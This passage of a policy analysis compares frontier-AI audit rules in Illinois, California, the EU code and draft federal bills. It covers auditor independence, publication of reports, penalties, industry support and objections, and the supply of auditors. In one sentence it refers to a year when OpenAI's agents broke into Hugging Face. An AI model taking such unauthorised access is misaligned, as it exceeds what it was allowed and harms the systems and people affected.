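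The developer chooses and pays the auditor. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the findings. These rules clearly exclude a firm that owns shares in the developer. But the act does not define a financial interest, so it is less clear whether they exclude a firm that earns most of its income from the developer or that advised it on the framework being audited. A developer can keep the same auditor indefinitely.

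Auditors are entitled to all materials reasonably necessary for their work, including unredacted versions of everything the company has published under the act. The company can require them to read the materials on its premises and can restrict copying or note-taking. These restrictions make sense for a document that explains how to defeat a safeguard, but an auditor without notes may struggle to defend a critical finding later.

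The act mentions access to materials but not to staff or models, so a company might refuse to let an auditor interview its engineers. The auditor would still have to describe the methods and the kind of information behind the report, so readers should be able to tell that no interviews took place.

### What the public and the state receive

Within 30 days of receiving the audit report, the developer must publish a high-level summary and a redacted copy. It must also send the redacted copy to the Attorney General and to the state's emergency management and homeland security agency. The clause removed from SB 53 would have required much less public disclosure.

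Illinois officials get little more of the report than the public does. They can ask for access to it, but the company may still redact it to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. Legislators evidently expected officials to receive some unredacted copies, since they exempted those copies from the public records law, but they gave officials no express right to demand one.

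A company that skips the audit faces a penalty of up to $1 million, or up to $3 million for a later violation. If the auditor finds that a developer broke its framework, the Attorney General has to sue to obtain a penalty. Unlike SB 1047, the act sets no penalty for a dishonest auditor.

The act sets no deadline for finishing an audit, so a developer that hired its auditor late in 2028 might not publish its first results until 2029. Audits also aren't tied to release dates, so a company could release several models in a year before an auditor looked at how it had handled the first.

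### California regulates auditors but requires no audit

On 9 September 2026 Governor Newsom signed two bills on AI auditing, SB 813 and AB 1405. Neither requires a frontier developer to undergo an audit. SB 813 expressly rules out such a duty for companies that develop, deploy or operate an AI model (GovBuddy, *SB 813*, 2026). AB 1405 places duties on auditors and a state agency but none on developers (CalMatters, *AB 1405*, 2026).

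An early version of SB 813 was much more ambitious. Private bodies designated by the Attorney General would have certified AI models, and certification would have given developers a defence in injury lawsuits. Legislators weakened this defence to a presumption that the developer had taken reasonable care, and later dropped the presumption (CalMatters, *SB 813*, 2026).

As of July 2026, the bill would have created a seven-member state commission to write two tiers of standards, one for minimum compliance with the law and one for companies that wanted to show they exceeded it. Legislators removed the commission too, so the signed text does not create one. Some descriptions of the law, including GovBuddy's summary, still mention it.

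The remaining provisions require California's Government Operations Agency to set criteria by 1 January 2028 for designating "independent verification organizations", which are auditors with demonstrated expertise in assessing AI risks. The agency must also write procedures for suspending them and convene working groups that include safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. If someone sues over harm from a model, an audit performed to a standard identified under the law is relevant evidence but does not decide the case.

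Under AB 1405, the same agency must open a public register of AI auditors by 1 January 2029. From then on, nobody may sell or conduct an audit of the internal controls that a company needs to comply with state law on AI without registering. The rules on independence are more specific than those in Illinois:

- An auditor may not evaluate its own work, such as a process it designed for the company.
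- A person who held a relevant job at the company in the previous 12 months may not work on the audit.
- Nobody may seek or accept a job with the company while auditing it.

The auditor must also disclose any material gaps in the evidence or access it received. Licensed accountants can follow their profession's rules instead of some of these requirements. The report goes to the audited company, which does not have to publish it. The agency can investigate complaints and remove an auditor from the register. In 2025, the agency estimated that an earlier version of the scheme would cost $5 million to $10 million a year, according to the Senate Committee on Appropriations' *AB 1405* (2025).

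An audit done only for Illinois would probably not require registration in California, because AB 1405 appears to concern compliance with California law. But a developer that uses one framework for both states might want a single audit to cover both, and from 2029 that auditor would have to meet California's stricter independence rules.

### Audits and model testing compared

The EU code requires outsiders to test the model itself, unless one of the exemptions in its Appendix 3.5 applies.

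| | Illinois SB 315 | California SB 813 and AB 1405 | EU code, Appendix 3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who checks | A third party with auditing competence and experience of using frontier safety experts | A registered auditor or designated verification organisation, if a company hires one | Qualified independent evaluators |
| What they check | Compliance with the framework and the other duties in section 10 | Internal controls needed to comply with state law; designated organisations also need expertise in assessing risks | The model's systemic risks |
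| When | Every year, regardless of releases | Whenever the company chooses | Before release, with some access afterwards |
| Who chooses and pays | The developer | The company that wants the audit | The developer chooses and usually pays |
| Who sees the result | The public and the state, with redactions | The audited company | The AI Office, where a report is available; evaluators may also publish |
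| What excuses a developer | Revenue of $500 million or less, or compliance with a designated federal law that requires equivalent audits | Nothing, because audits are voluntary | A similarly safe earlier model, or a failed search for evaluators |

A large developer that has signed the EU code and is covered in Illinois could face both kinds of check. If evaluators found before release that a model could help with a cyberattack, an auditor might discover a year later that managers had ignored the finding. The evaluators and the auditor wouldn't necessarily see each other's evidence. Unlike the EU code, Illinois law doesn't exempt a developer that can't find anyone to do the work.

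### OpenAI and Anthropic in favour

MLex (2026) reported that OpenAI and Anthropic supported the Illinois law and both California bills. OpenAI's leadership had opposed SB 1047 in 2024, but the Illinois law requires less than that bill would have, because its auditors will not have to judge whether releasing a model was an unreasonable risk.

In June 2026 OpenAI also proposed a "reverse federalism", in which Congress would write the three states' laws into federal law and then override the states, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026). CNHI's *Illinois bill regulating powerful AI models advances* reported that Illinois lawmakers were seeking a "de facto" national standard at the urging of industry lobbyists. A company that expects to be regulated has good reason to support a modest audit requirement, especially if Congress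 might then stop states from imposing a tougher one.

When Newsom signed the California bills, Chris Lehane of OpenAI gave a different reason for preferring a federal rule. He argued that federal policymakers could set consistent standards for assessors' qualifications, security and access to sensitive information. This is a fair point about model testing, because evaluators examining dangerous capabilities may need information that a state is poorly equipped to protect.

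Anthropic has asked for much more than Illinois requires. In 2025 it praised SB 53 for relying on disclosure, but in June 2026 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that it was "time to go beyond transparency". The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026) quotes his essay at length. Amodei compares frontier models to aircraft and wants qualified third parties to test them for risks from cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research. Under his proposal, the government could block or reverse the release of a model that failed.

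Anthropic's proposal, published alongside the essay, would have independent evaluators examine a developer's most capable models and publish a review of the developer's risk report. The evaluators would state whether they agreed with the report's main claims and whether its redactions were appropriate. This goes further than Illinois's audit or the EU code, which allows evaluators to publish but does not require them to.

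### Trade groups' objections

The California Chamber of Commerce, TechNet, TechCA and the Computer & Communications Industry Association opposed an earlier version of AB 1405. In a letter that the Assembly committee quoted, they called today's system of AI auditing "virtually non-existent", with no comprehensive standards for audits or auditors' conduct, and too few resources for such complex work. They wanted auditors to be certified professionals who would protect trade secrets and face legal consequences for misconduct.

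The committee drew the opposite conclusion. It took the letter as a sign that the main obstacle was the lack of rules about who may audit and how, and thought the two bills would help to supply those rules. The final AB 1405 meets some of the groups' demands by providing for a register, independence rules and a way to report misconduct. It does not require auditors to pass an examination or hold a professional certificate.

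The Chamber also doubted that seven commissioners could know enough to judge AI standards for fields as different as healthcare, finance and cybersecurity. Legislators dropped the commission, which largely answers this objection. The Chamber's other concern was legal, as it did not know whether voluntary standards would in practice become benchmarks that regulators expected companies to meet.

SB 813 only partly addresses that concern. A company is not liable merely because it failed to meet a standard, but it can show a court that it passed an audit. If several large developers buy audits for that reason, a rival without one may find it harder to persuade a jury that it took enough care.

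The cost objection depends on how many states write their own rules. TechNet warned that companies could face conflicting definitions of best practice because Ohio and Connecticut were pursuing separate schemes. BSA, another software industry group, told MLex that California should build on national and international work. Illinois alone adds little to this problem because auditors there can use any generally accepted standard.

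### The supply of auditors

The shortage of auditors is less serious for Illinois than the trade groups suggest, because the state needs so few. Its thresholds match those of SB 53, which covered five companies by the San Francisco Public Press's count. Even if that number doubled by 2028, Illinois would need only ten audits a year. Large audit firms also routinely check promises against records, and they could hire a few specialists to interpret the tests.

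Qualified auditors would be harder to find if a rule required them to test models. Few of the 20 organisations that the EU's AI Office chose for its July workshop are likely to have expertise in every kind of risk. This is one argument for starting with compliance audits.

The NYU center also expects the Illinois law to create the auditing expertise it needs, because audit firms have until 2028 to prepare and will have guaranteed customers. California's privacy committee reasoned similarly in 2025, when it proposed starting audits in 2030. Nobody has yet shown that 18 months is long enough, but the center's prediction is plausible for a compliance audit.

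The small market creates a harder problem with auditors' independence. If only five companies must buy audits, an auditor that loses one of them loses a fifth of its potential clients. A developer that dislikes a critical report can hire another auditor the next year, and Illinois does not require it to explain why. Anthropic's proposal includes government funding or a common fund for evaluators, so that they would not depend on any one developer. Neither Illinois nor California has adopted either kind of funding.

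### Two years after SB 1047's start date

Mission Local reported that Scott Wiener and others now regard Newsom's 2024 veto of SB 1047 as a mistake. The audits required by the bill would have begun on 1 January 2026, exactly two years before those in Illinois.

California's losses in those two years are less certain. The first auditors would probably have written some poor reports, because they would have had few standards to follow. But they could have asked developers for internal records in the year OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, and the profession would have had two years of practice by 2028.

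The veto also stopped California from banning unreasonably risky releases, which no state does today. Newsom at least accepted that the state needs qualified auditors when he signed SB 813 and AB 1405.

### Whether one state's audit can serve the whole country

Several lawyers and researchers treat the three state laws as a single system. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* (2026) calls them "essentially a national framework". Dunne (2026), in *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation*, thinks the states deliberately coordinated them.

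California and New York could act on an Illinois audit without passing audit laws of their own, because a developer usually sells the same model in every state and anybody can read an audit report on its website. Suppose an Illinois auditor finds that a company skipped the tests it had promised in its framework. If the company uses the same framework in California, the Attorney General there could sue it under SB 53. New York's DFS could ask the company for an explanation.

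A company could limit this effect by publishing a separate, less demanding framework for Illinois, the only one the auditor would have to check. That might embarrass the company, but OpenAI and Anthropic already put some of their commitments in voluntary policies outside their legal frameworks. Redactions could also remove details that another state's lawyers would need. The audit does not cover duties that exist only elsewhere, such as New York's requirement to describe safety measures "in detail".

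Other states may add their own audits. Justine Gluck, an analyst at the Future of Privacy Forum, told MLex that 2027 would be "the year of the AI audit". Virginia and Connecticut have set up working groups and pilot programmes, and New York's legislators have a new audit bill in committee.

### Audits in federal bills

In June 2026, US Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a draft federal law with a stricter audit requirement than Illinois's. According to the Assembly committee's analysis, a large developer would have had to hire a licensed verification organisation twice a year. The organisation would have had access to staff and records, and would have checked compliance and judged whether the company's framework was adequate. A federal center would have licensed the auditors, reviewed their results and referred problems for enforcement.

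The House Democratic Commission on AI opposed the draft within hours, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). In July Obernolte and Trahan introduced a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act. PolicyRisk's *HR9925* describes the bill's audits as annual, with a summary and a redacted report published within 30 days, much as in Illinois.

The FRONTIER Act would close one large gap in the state laws by counting stolen model weights and loss of control as critical safety incidents even if nobody is hurt (Office of Rep. Trahan, *The FRONTIER Act*, 2026). But it would also stop states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on developers in several areas, including third-party audits. Illinois enacted its audit duty about two weeks before the sponsors introduced the bill, but the duty does not begin until 2028, so companies and the state might disagree about whether it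 counts as new.

Illinois's law lets a developer follow a designated federal rule instead of the state's, but only if that rule also requires independent audits at least substantially equivalent to Illinois's. A federal law that required only disclosure would not qualify, though Congress could still override the state law directly. The FRONTIER Act had not advanced when Newsom signed the California bills in September.
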